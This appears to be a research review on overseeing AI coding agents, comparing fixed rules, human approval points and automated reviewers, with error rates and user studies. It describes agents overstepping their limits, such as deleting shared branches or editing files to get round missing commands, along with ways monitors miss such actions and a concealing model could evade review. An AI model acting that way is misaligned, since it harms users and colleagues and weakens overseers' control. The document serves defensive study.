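### Who writes the rules

People who favour fixed rules generally admit that writing them is hard. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make errors when they write them by hand. Each new set of tools also needs new policies. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) compares its own defence with Progent, which required writing policies for three agents that Progent's published rules didn't cover.

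Models can write some of these rules. When Wang, Poskitt and Sun had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules from a few examples, its rules for code caught 87.26% of the risky cases, but its rules for a robot caught only 70.96% of the dangerous ones. Some rules were too narrow and protected only the files mentioned in the examples, while others were too broad. For example, when told to prevent harmful spills, o1 banned pouring altogether, so the robot could no longer water a plant. Even a careful human author may be unable to write rules that capture everything a user means.

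### What the gate can't check

Even a gate with good rules can use only the information it receives. Shi and colleagues left two AgentDojo tasks out of their test because the planted text steered the agent from one legitimate hotel to another. The user's request allows both bookings, so no rule about tools and arguments could distinguish them. Progent also doesn't check what the agent writes to the user.

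A correct rule can fail when information is missing. FORGE can block an email to an outsider if the email depends on both untrusted text and sensitive data. But it treats any fact it can't establish as false, so this rule won't protect a payroll file that nobody has marked as sensitive.

The problem is worst for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A call such as `click(x, y)` could log in or delete a file, depending on what is at that position. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) couldn't write useful data policies for clicks, so *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* adapts CaMeL without them. Its plans have to cover what might appear on the screen, so they contain about 40 branching points on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. False information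 on the screen could still determine which planned branch the agent took.

Coding agents have a milder version of the same problem, since the AgentSpec rule would have missed a delete command inside a script. A second check closer to where the command takes effect, such as GitHub's branch protection, would still catch it, because the server receives a request to delete a particular branch no matter how the agent produced it.

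## The case for human approval before consequential actions

A gate could have blocked the deletion of the shared branches, but only if somebody had decided beforehand that agents must never delete them. With an approval point, a person decides after the agent has proposed a particular command, and that person may know what "clean up old branches" meant.

### What the prompt leaves out

Wang, Li and Tian argue that agents need human decisions of this kind. Any automatic check on whether an action suits the user needs a statement of what the user wants, and usually the prompt is the only one available. Prompts are imprecise, and one like "Fix this bug" doesn't specify which files the agent may change. A prompt can also permit too much. A user who writes "read the file and follow its instructions" has authorised any instructions an attacker may have put in the file.

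More capable models will interpret vague prompts better, but some ambiguities will remain because the information that would resolve them isn't in the prompt or anywhere else the model can look. Suppose one of the old branches hasn't changed for eight months, and the user knows that the colleague who wrote it is coming back from leave on Monday to finish it. A model could read the whole repository without learning this. A better model might realise that it should ask the user, but it couldn't find out without asking.

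Wang, Li and Tian cite experiments on programming tasks with missing details, in which letting agents ask for clarification improved their success by up to 74%. This suggests that users often have information that agents need, though the figure measures completed tasks, not avoided harm.

Users usually know what they want better than they know what a command will do. For example, the person who asked for the clean-up may not know who else uses a branch. Some of the missing information could also go into a fixed policy in advance, although Wang, Li and Tian argue that nobody can foresee every permission an agent will need, because new sub-goals come up as it works.

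A second model could answer in the user's place, but it would lack the same information. An attacker who can mislead the agent with hidden instructions may also mislead the second model. Designers can reduce this risk by restricting what the second model reads and decides. Wang, Li and Tian accept that this may work for narrow, structured questions but doubt that it works for the open-ended ones that matter most.

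Wang, Li and Tian also consider it more reliable for people to state what they want than for a model to infer it. If a user allows an agent to read files in the project folder, ordinary code can check every attempt with certainty. A model deciding whether some system file is relevant to fixing a web application must guess at things the user never mentioned. This argument supports fixed rules as much as approval points, because a person writes the rules. Wang, Li and Tian count both as human participation, so their case is mainly against leaving the decision to models alone.

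### What companies have built

Wang, Li and Tian's remaining argument comes from company practice. Of the 21 agent products they examined in April 2026, 15 could stop and ask a person to approve an action, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Devin and Manus. None used what they call intent anchoring, in which software compares each action with the user's original request and the user makes no explicit security decision, although five of the papers they reviewed had proposed it. They treat this as a natural experiment in which companies working separately all found that they needed people.

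The survey shows that approval was normal, but that could be because a yes-or-no prompt is easy to build and moves some of the blame for a bad action from the company to the user. The survey's count of zero for intent anchoring is probably out of date, because Claude Code now uses an automated reviewer by default on most subscription plans, and this reviewer takes the user's request into account.

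Wang, Li and Tian describe a developer who asks for one change to a login system and then has to answer dozens of approval prompts. They propose improving today's prompts, as researchers did with browser security warnings. Most people ignored the early warnings, but more heeded them after designers simplified the wording and showed the warnings less often. Finding out whether people catch harmful actions in practice requires measurement.

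### Responsibility and control

A person can take responsibility for a decision even if they judge no better than a model. Willison quotes a 1979 IBM training slide that reads "A computer can never be held accountable," followed by the conclusion that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. Willison uses it to argue against replacing staff with agents, and adds that putting an agent on a performance improvement plan would make no sense.

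The same reasoning supports requiring approval for actions such as payments or deletions. If a named employee approved a refund, the company can ask why, and the employee can learn from a mistake. But the person who started the agent and the company that deployed it are partly responsible whether or not anyone clicked "yes", and it would be unfair to blame an employee for approving a command they had no way to understand. Accountability is therefore a reason to ask people who have the authority and knowledge to decide. In the branch example, that might be the colleagues whose work was on the server.

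*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes five levels of system, ranked by how much control people give up. At the lowest, a program only displays the model's output, and people control everything else. Over the next three levels, the model gains the power to choose between two paths, to choose a tool and its inputs, and to decide whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code, and the system is in control.

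Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risk to people rises as users give up control. At a low level of autonomy, an inaccurate model picks the wrong tool, while at a higher level, one error leads to others. They accept that more autonomous systems can be more helpful, but they prefer semi-autonomous ones, in which people keep some control.

They reached this conclusion by reviewing products and earlier research, and did not compare how often systems at each level cause harm. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". Ordinary coding agents already write and run code, but one inside a sandbox would not qualify, even if nobody approved its commands. The argument therefore supports limiting autonomy in general, and human approval is one way to do that.

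### The duty of oversight in European law

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

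The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. A system already on the market by then will generally come under the rules only if its design changes significantly. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

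Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so monitoring and a stop button may be enough for some systems. But these would be of little use against an agent that can delete thousands of files within minutes. If a high-risk system can do irreversible damage that quickly, its provider may find it hard to make oversight effective unless a person approves such actions in advance.

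The Act comes closest to an approval point in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act focuses on providers and does too little to address how design and context cause automation bias. Context matters for approval points because, for instance, an employer decides how many approval requests each employee must answer in an hour.

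### How an approval point works

In the branch example, an approval point would work like this:

1. The model requests `git push origin --delete`, followed by the names of the branches. A rule in the harness marks this command as one that needs approval.
2. The harness pauses the run. It saves the pending call, with its exact arguments, and the conversation so far.
3. The harness shows the call to the user, or sends it to somebody else who has the authority to approve it.
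4. The person answers, and the harness records the answer and who gave it.
5. If the answer is yes, the harness runs the saved call and adds the output to the context. If it is no, the harness adds a refusal and any comment the person wrote.
6. The harness sends the context back to the model, and the loop resumes.

The pause for approval can last a minute or a weekend, and the model doesn't have to keep running in the meantime. If the harness has saved everything to disk, the run can resume after the computer restarts.

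After approval, the harness must run the call it saved, because the model might write a different command if it had to produce it again. The harness should also check that the branches are unchanged before it deletes them. If a colleague adds work to one of them on Saturday, an approval from Friday doesn't cover deleting that work.

A refusal doesn't end the task, so an agent told only "no" could try a different command with the same effect. A comment such as "only my local branches" works better because it supplies what the prompt left out. Devin and Microsoft's Agent Framework accept comments with an approval, and LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the person edit a call before it runs.

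Most products in Wang, Li and Tian's survey offer a simpler yes-or-no choice, with an option to remember the answer. Each "always allow" lets the agent do more without asking, and users rarely take these permissions back.

Approval also has to cover every route to the action. In *SemaClaw*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise systems that add permission checks separately to each application or tool, because nobody knows in advance which route an agent will take. They build the checks into the software that runs the agent, so that high-risk operations require explicit permission.

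Someone must also decide which actions are consequential enough to need approval. Codex runs most commands inside its sandbox and requests approval when one needs to go beyond it. RTBAS, a research system, estimates the risk of each action and requests approval only for the dangerous ones. In controlled experiments, it stopped every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%, but none of the 21 products had adopted it.

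### Actions, plans and finished results

Approving individual actions gives the most precise control, because the person sees exactly what will run, but it also requires the most knowledge. A user who doesn't know Git may not realise that `git push origin --delete` removes branches from a shared server. Wang, Li and Tian found that the most common approval prompts are often the least informative. Many show a single line of raw command, and the default prompts in Manus and in ChatGPT's tool for calling outside services give almost no context.

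A plan is easier to understand. "Delete all branches on the team's server that are more than six months old" would have revealed the misunderstanding to almost anyone. Approving one plan can also replace dozens of separate approvals. But the agent writes its plan before it has done most of the work, so the plan may not list the branches it will delete. And the approval limits the agent only if the harness checks that later actions stay within the plan.

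Reviewing a finished result lets the person judge the work as a whole. This works well if the agent used a separate copy, because rejecting the result then leaves the original intact. It would not have helped with the remote branches, which were gone before there was a result to review.

Teams can combine these methods. Devin asks its user to review a plan at the start and the finished code at the end. A team could add approval for the few actions in between that nobody can undo.

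An agent can also ask a person for help. Zhu and colleagues' system lets the agent ask questions as well as request permission, and Microsoft's framework can refer a decision to a person when the agent's confidence falls below a set level. A question such as "Do you mean the shared branches too?" can reveal an ambiguity that no rule covers. Wang, Li and Tian suggest looking for such ambiguities before the agent starts, while the user is still thinking about the task.

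However, an agent that has confidently misread a request has no reason to ask for clarification. Shapira and colleagues' OpenClaw agents, for example, couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. Questions that depend on the agent's own judgement are useful, but they aren't a guardrail, because the agent can choose not to ask them.

### What asking is worth

A simple model from alignment theory shows when human approval is worth having. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot tries to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

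Let U be the value of the action to the person, which may be negative. The robot doesn't know U, but it can estimate how likely each value is. Its options have these average values:

- acting without asking: E[U]
- refusing to act: 0
- asking a perfect judge: E[max(U, 0)]

E means the average over the possible values of U. A perfect judge allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the result is the larger of U and 0, which is never less than either. Asking a perfect judge is therefore at least as good as either alternative, and it is better than both if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

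In the original game the robot decides whether to ask, whereas at an approval point the harness makes the agent ask. The same arithmetic shows how much the approval point is worth to the user. Suppose 98% of an agent's proposed actions are worth +1 each and the other 2% are worth −100 each. Acting without asking is then worth 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02 per action on average. If the agent asks a perfect judge, who allows all the good actions and none of the harmful ones, the average rises to 0.98 × 1 = +0.98.

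Real people miss things. If the person approves every good action but catches only a share c of the harmful ones, and asking costs nothing, then asking is worth

0.98 − 2 × (1 − c) = 2c − 1.02

| Choice | Average value per action |
|---|---|
| Act without asking | −1.02 |
| Refuse every action | 0 |
| Ask someone who approves everything | −1.02 |
| Ask someone who catches 50% of harmful actions | −0.02 |
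| Ask someone who catches 75% | +0.48 |
| Ask a perfect judge | +0.98 |

Asking is better than refusing only if 2c − 1.02 is above zero, so the person must catch more than 51% of the harmful actions. If they catch less than that, the user would do better not to let the agent take this kind of action.

The threshold rises if people make other mistakes or if the value of their time is counted. A person who also rejects a tenth of the good actions must catch about 56% of the harmful ones. The same is true if each question takes up time worth 0.1, a tenth of the value of a good action.

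If harm is rarer, with only 0.5% of actions harmful, acting without asking is worth +0.495 on average, so the user's best alternative to asking becomes letting the agent act. If asking has no downside, a person who approves every good action improves the result by catching any harmful ones. If each question subtracts 0.1 from the result, the person must catch more than 20% of harmful actions to improve it. Approval points are thus easiest to justify where harm is common or severe enough to outweigh the burden of asking, and where the person can still recognise most of it.

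Asking a person for approval has no value if their answer is unrelated to the action's consequences. Approving at random can't do better on average than the better of always acting and always refusing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a toddler alone inside, where a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

They also study a person who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. This assumption may be too optimistic for coding agents, because a disastrous command can look as ordinary as a harmless one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops it and shows that, for any pattern of human error, the robot's best choice depends on five statistics.

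The model measures only the value to the person who answers. That person may not know or care how deleting a shared branch would affect colleagues, so they could approve the deletion even if they judged their own interests perfectly.

### Learning when to ask

The off-switch game involves a single decision, but an agent may take hundreds of actions, and each question takes up somebody's time. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the model to many steps. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and at the same moment the person chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The agent's action goes ahead unchanged unless the agent asks and the person is overseeing, in which case the person can change or stop it.

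In the main version, the agent and the person share a score, which drops with each unsafe action, question and moment of oversight. Overman and Bayati prove that if the two can avoid all unsafe actions, some way of doing so loses the fewest points for questions and oversight. Neither player can reduce that loss further alone without risking an unsafe action.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, if the agent benefits from acting instead of asking at some step, the person is no worse off. This is obvious when their scores are identical, since whatever helps one helps the other. The more general version assumes that their interests are closely linked and that the person gains nothing from the questions themselves. If the agent and the person each also have a private reward of up to κ per step, the person's loss can reach 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ sets how much future steps count. With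 γ = 0.99, that is 400κ, so even a slight conflict of interest could weaken the guarantee considerably.

Overman and Bayati tested the idea in a small simulation. They trained an agent to cross a grid, then added lava in three places on its usual route. The simulated person could recognise danger but didn't know the way to the goal, and corrected the agent by choosing a safe move at random. The penalty was 50 points for an unsafe move and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. During training, the rate of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero. The agent and the simulated person also learned to ask and oversee less often, in 28.2% of steps instead of about half, and the agent still reached the goal.

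This suggests that an overseer can be useful without being as good at the task as the agent. But the simulated person never chose an unsafe correction, which is a much higher standard than catching 51% of harmful actions. In a second test, language models played both the agent and the person on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The two models learned when to ask and when to oversee, but Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people to future work.

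Their game also depends on the agent choosing to ask, because the person can't intervene otherwise. They designed it this way to study what would make an agent defer to people where forced intervention is impractical or impossible. An approval point in the harness doesn't need the agent's cooperation, but somebody has to decide in advance which actions trigger it.

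## The case for automated reviewers in place of human approval

Human approval depends on a person reading each request carefully, but a busy agent can produce hundreds. An automated reviewer checks every command in full, without fatigue. In an experiment by Anthropic, the reviewer in Claude Code blocked 89% of dangerous commands regardless of session length, while paid human testers blocked far fewer.

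An automated reviewer can also consider what the user meant, which fixed rules cannot. Suppose a user writes "delete login-old from the server" and the agent requests `git push origin --delete login-old`. The AgentSpec rule that protects shared branches would block this command, even though the user asked for it. A reviewer that has the user's message can allow it and still block the same kind of command when the user has only said "clean up old branches". Users can also set limits in ordinary language. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a user tells the agent to wait for a review before deploying, Claude Code's reviewer treats that as a reason to block deployments until the user lifts the condition.

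Commands inside scripts, which that AgentSpec rule would miss, are also less of a problem for an automated reviewer. Anthropic instructs its reviewer to judge what an action would do, so when the agent runs a script it wrote, the reviewer should assess the script's contents.

OpenAI has a similar system called Auto-review. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give another reason to use a separate model. Developers optimise the main agent to complete tasks, so it may treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run, and developers can test and improve it separately.

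Many users already let agents act with little human approval. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had pre-approved every command beginning with `python`, which lets an agent run almost anything. One configuration file gave Codex standing permission to start another copy of itself with its safeguards off.

### How auto mode checks an action

Anthropic launched its reviewer, which it calls auto mode, in March 2026. The launch post, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommends it as a middle path between approving every action and approving none. It also warns that the reviewer may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous. An action goes through up to four checks:

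1. The harness applies the user's own rules. It sets aside any permission broad enough to let arbitrary code run, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the reviewer.
2. The harness allows most read-only actions and edits inside the project, which the user can inspect through version control.
3. Everything else goes to a fast filter. A model answers only yes or no to the question of whether to block, with an instruction to err towards blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs.
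4. If the answer is yes, the model receives the same input again and reasons about it before giving a final verdict.

The two stages share one prompt, apart from the last instruction. The prompt lists more than twenty kinds of action to block and a few exceptions, and describes the repositories and services that the user trusts. The model compares the action with the blocked kinds, then with the exceptions, and then considers whether the user authorised it. Willison's (2026) comment on the launch, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, reproduces some of the default rules, including one that blocks deleting remote branches.

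The fast filter should therefore flag `git push origin --delete`. The reasoning stage must then decide whether "clean up old branches" authorised deleting these branches on the server. Under Anthropic's prompt, anything the agent chose on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The agent chose both the server and the pattern, so the reasoning stage should block the command.

### What the reviewer doesn't read

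In the original design, the reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes everything the agent wrote about its actions, so the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision by claiming, for instance, that the branches are its own. The harness also removes tool outputs, because planted instructions usually arrive in them. If such an instruction makes the agent send passwords to a stranger, the reviewer can tell from the command alone that the user never asked for this.

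When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results to the reviewer's input, the reviewer did worse on overeager actions, perhaps because the transcript was longer and the agent's account influenced the verdict. With only the tool calls, the reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

With this design, the reviewer often can't tell what a command will affect. If the agent cancels job abc123, the reviewer can't check whether that ID came from a list of the user's jobs or whether the agent made it up. In the branch example, the reviewer doesn't receive the list of branches or their authors' names. Anthropic has since added some information back. The reviewer now reads the project's CLAUDE.md file, and before a command that might discard uncommitted work, the harness checks for such work and reports what it finds.

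The agent still reads tool results, so a separate probe scans them for planted instructions and adds a warning if it finds any. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to test the defences, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each on software from July 2026. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, with the permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of this result.

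### What happens after a block

When the reviewer blocks an action, the harness sends the agent a refusal with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. Waiting for a person each time would bring back the interruptions that auto mode is supposed to remove, and one mistaken block could delay a long run. With a refusal, the agent can usually recover from a mistaken block in a single retry.

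Because an agent could use its retries to do the same harm another way, the harness returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session. In the original version, the run ended if nobody was there to answer. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. Unattended runs have therefore lost this safeguard, although the reviewer must still approve each new attempt that needs review.

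### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic published the first error rates on 25 March 2026. It measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 overeager actions from real sessions and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
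| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage receives only the actions the filter flagged, so it can clear an action but can't block one the filter has already passed. Adding it can therefore only lower the false positive rate and raise the miss rate. In 10,000 harmless calls, it reduces mistaken blocks from about 850 to 40, but it also raises the share of overeager actions that get through from about one in fifteen to one in six.

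The 17% rate represents only nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected actions that an employee had refused or that somebody had flagged afterwards, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic calls the result a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully.

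### Mistaking a vague request for consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes), the reviewer took this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite a branch's history on the server.

The same mistake can happen with a request to "clean up old branches". A reviewer could correctly identify that the command permanently deletes shared branches, but still allow it because the user asked for a clean-up. Yet nothing in the request suggests that the user would accept losing a colleague's work. Anthropic tried to correct this error by rewording the prompt, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

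The current documentation says that a user who approves an action in conversation after a block must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" is not enough unless it also names the branch. An approval normally covers one action. To have old branches deleted, the user might have to write "delete login-old and search-test from the server". This should reduce mistakes because the reviewer has less to interpret, but the user has to do some of the work that the reviewer was meant to save.

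### From an option to the default

Anthropic strengthened auto mode during 2026 with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that tested it with synthetic attacks. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would normally attempt, so the 7% isn't comparable with the earlier 17%.

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The result favours the automated reviewer, but a model graded the sessions, and users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

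By late November, auto mode had become the built-in default on every plan for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. It evaluates only requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits. For example, deleting a remote branch requires network access, which the default sandbox blocks, so Codex's request to do this would go to Auto-review.

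Trębacz and colleagues give the example of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and asked the user in three, so people had to answer three requests instead of 720.

Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, OpenAI's receives tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, and it can run its own read-only checks, according to *Auto-review*. It therefore has more evidence about what a command will affect, but it is also more exposed to planted text and the agent's explanations. It interrupts the agent's turn after refusing three requests in a row or ten of the last fifty.

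Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. In the Trajectory Labs test, attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% with full access. Full access also removes the sandbox, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference. OpenAI has since released a new version. Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on Auto-review to stop a model that hides its aims. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox.

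### Independent tests

Anthropic's 17% came from ordinary work. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests written to be unclear about what the agent may change. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts to delete branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The prompts vary in how vague they are, how many objects they might cover and how much damage a mistake could do. The researchers decided in advance which objects the agent was allowed to change.

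The agent attempted 253 changes, and 142 of them affected something outside the permitted set. Auto mode let 115 of these (81.0%) through and blocked 19.8% of the permitted changes. One cause of the misses was that edits inside the project were exempt from review. The benchmark kept its lists of jobs and stored files there, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited the lists directly. The reviewer never received these 93 edits. Of the actions it did receive, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. For changes to branches, where the agent used only Git commands, it missed 17 of the 22 harmful actions.

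Ji and colleagues caution against comparing these figures with Anthropic's 17%, because they chose cases close to the limits of what the user had authorised. In a later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and on a third harness, Qwen Code. The reviewers missed 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. None blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

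In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. For example, one request was to delete old files for certain tickets, with no mention that only the user's own files counted. Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the missing limits to each request and had the reviewers judge the same actions again. Codex's miss rate fell from 92% to between 20% and 26%, and Qwen Code's fell from 80% to 20%.

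The table shows the change for Claude Code, next to its results in other tests. The last column gives the average value per action in the earlier example, where 2% of actions are harmful and worth −100 each, and the rest are worth +1. If a reviewer misses a share m of harmful actions and blocks a share f of harmless ones, this average is 0.98 × (1 − f) − 2m.

| Test of Claude Code's reviewer | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Average value |
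|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's real sessions | 17% | 0.4% | +0.64 |
| AmPermBench, actions the reviewer received | 70.3% | 31.9% | −0.74 |
| Later study, original requests judged again | 67% | 42% | −0.77 |
| Later study, limits stated | 8% | 2% | +0.80 |

Acting with no review is worth −1.02 in this example, and refusing everything is worth 0. When requests are vague, the reviewer is therefore better than no review, but forbidding this kind of action is better still. The calculation slightly understates the reviewer's value because it counts a blocked harmless action as worth 0, even though the agent may find another way to do the job.

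Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When the agents repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. But the sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a user's own might not be. Some errors also remained. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only medium-risk, and approved 16 of them, nearly always for reasons such as the damage being small or reversible.

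A reviewer may also not know what a command will do. `make clean && make` might delete temporary files in one project and all the source code in another, depending on a file whose contents don't appear in the command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a system that first runs each command in an isolated container and gives the reviewer a short report of its effects. If the reviewer blocks the command, Caper restores the container to its earlier state.

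Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly destroys a file. Harm occurred in 62.7% of these tasks with auto mode and in 6.9% when Caper replaced auto mode's reviewer. On a broader set of 682 tasks, harm fell less, from 14.8% to 10.0%. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so these figures are better evidence about the design than about Anthropic's product. The reports also reduced mistaken blocks by Caper's reviewer, from 61.8% of the harmless versions of the tasks to 1.0%.

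Caper can't undo effects outside the container, so it disconnects the network while a command runs. For the branch deletion, it could report only that Git had tried to reach the server.

### Shared blind spots and missing guarantees

A reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent if the two run on similar models. In Ji and colleagues' test, both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the agent takes "clean up old branches" to include shared ones, a reviewer on the same model may well interpret it the same way.

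Defenders can reply that the reviewer has a different prompt and no task to finish, and that in Claude Code it doesn't read the agent's reasoning. The miss rates on real overeager actions and on AmPermBench already include the effect of any shared blind spots, because agents actually proposed those actions. Claude Code also now lets people choose a different model for the reviewer.

However, changing the model helped less than one might expect. Yang and colleagues had nine models judge the same actions, and the one that best distinguished permitted actions from out-of-scope ones still missed 29% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 30% of the permitted ones. Stronger models didn't reduce misses in Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the reasoning stage, which the harness counts as a block. Shared blind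 spots are therefore probably not the main problem on these tasks, because even an unrelated model would lack the rule it needed.

Willison objects that any protection based on a model is unpredictable, and prefers a sandbox that deterministically restricts files and network connections. For instance, auto mode's default rules allow an agent to install the packages that a project lists, so they would not stop an attack through a compromised package. Such an attack on the LiteLLM package came to light on the morning of auto mode's launch. However, a sandbox and a reviewer can work together, as they do in Codex.

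### A decision that belongs to the user

Wang, Li and Tian argued that only the user knows some of the information an agent needs. The 132 actions that broke unstated rules are good evidence for this. A reviewer could not have worked out those rules from what it was given, so the most it could do was recognise that the request was too vague and block the action.

Auto mode mostly follows the user's decisions. In a test for *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, it allowed every call that the researchers presented as the user's own instruction. Users can also write rules that always require a person's approval for certain actions, such as any `git push`, and leave the rest to the automated reviewer.

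The harder cases are decisions the user hasn't thought about. Yang and colleagues recommend asking for clarification when the limits are uncertain, but according to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without stopping to ask.

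## Do people catch harmful actions when asked to approve them?

The choice between a human approver and an automated reviewer depends largely on how often people refuse a harmful action when asked to approve it. In the earlier example, where 2% of actions were harmful, asking was better than forbidding the action only if the person caught more than 51% of the harmful cases. In one experiment from August 2026, professional testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. In another from the same month, people with no software background stopped about 60% of the actions they hadn't requested.

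Much of the dispute concerns approval fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention after answering many requests. Anthropic cites this fatigue as a main reason for building auto mode, but it explains only part of the difference between the two results.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about the permission prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

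The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. It allowed only six that the testers refused.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Claude Code's ordinary users reject 3% of all prompts, though most prompts are probably harmless. The testers' 5% is barely higher, so after 50 prompts they may hardly have been telling dangerous commands from safe ones. Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused harmless commands, which would have shown this directly. It also doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to make the swap. Unless the timing was random, the testers who had answered 50 prompts may simply have been the ones who clicked fastest.

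Fatigue within a session can't be the whole explanation, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may already have been in the habit of clicking "yes", or may not have cared much about a project that wasn't theirs.

The choice of commands also favoured the automated reviewer, because a model can recognise a clearly dangerous command without any information about the user. In the independent tests described earlier, Claude Code's reviewer missed more than half of the out-of-scope actions when the limits of a request weren't stated. The main argument for asking people is that they have information the model lacks, but the testers in Anthropic's study were working on a stranger's code and had no such information to use. The study is therefore strong evidence about whether people pay attention to what they approve, but weak evidence about how well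 they judge it.

### Seven unrequested actions in a day

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 Americans who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, a trip to the airport and some planning in the evening. The assistant took 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven were overreach:

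- calling the airport to confirm the flight;
- adding $12 travel insurance;
- buying a $25 lounge pass;
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet;
- reading recent bank transactions;
- reading private messages;
- posting publicly that the user was travelling.

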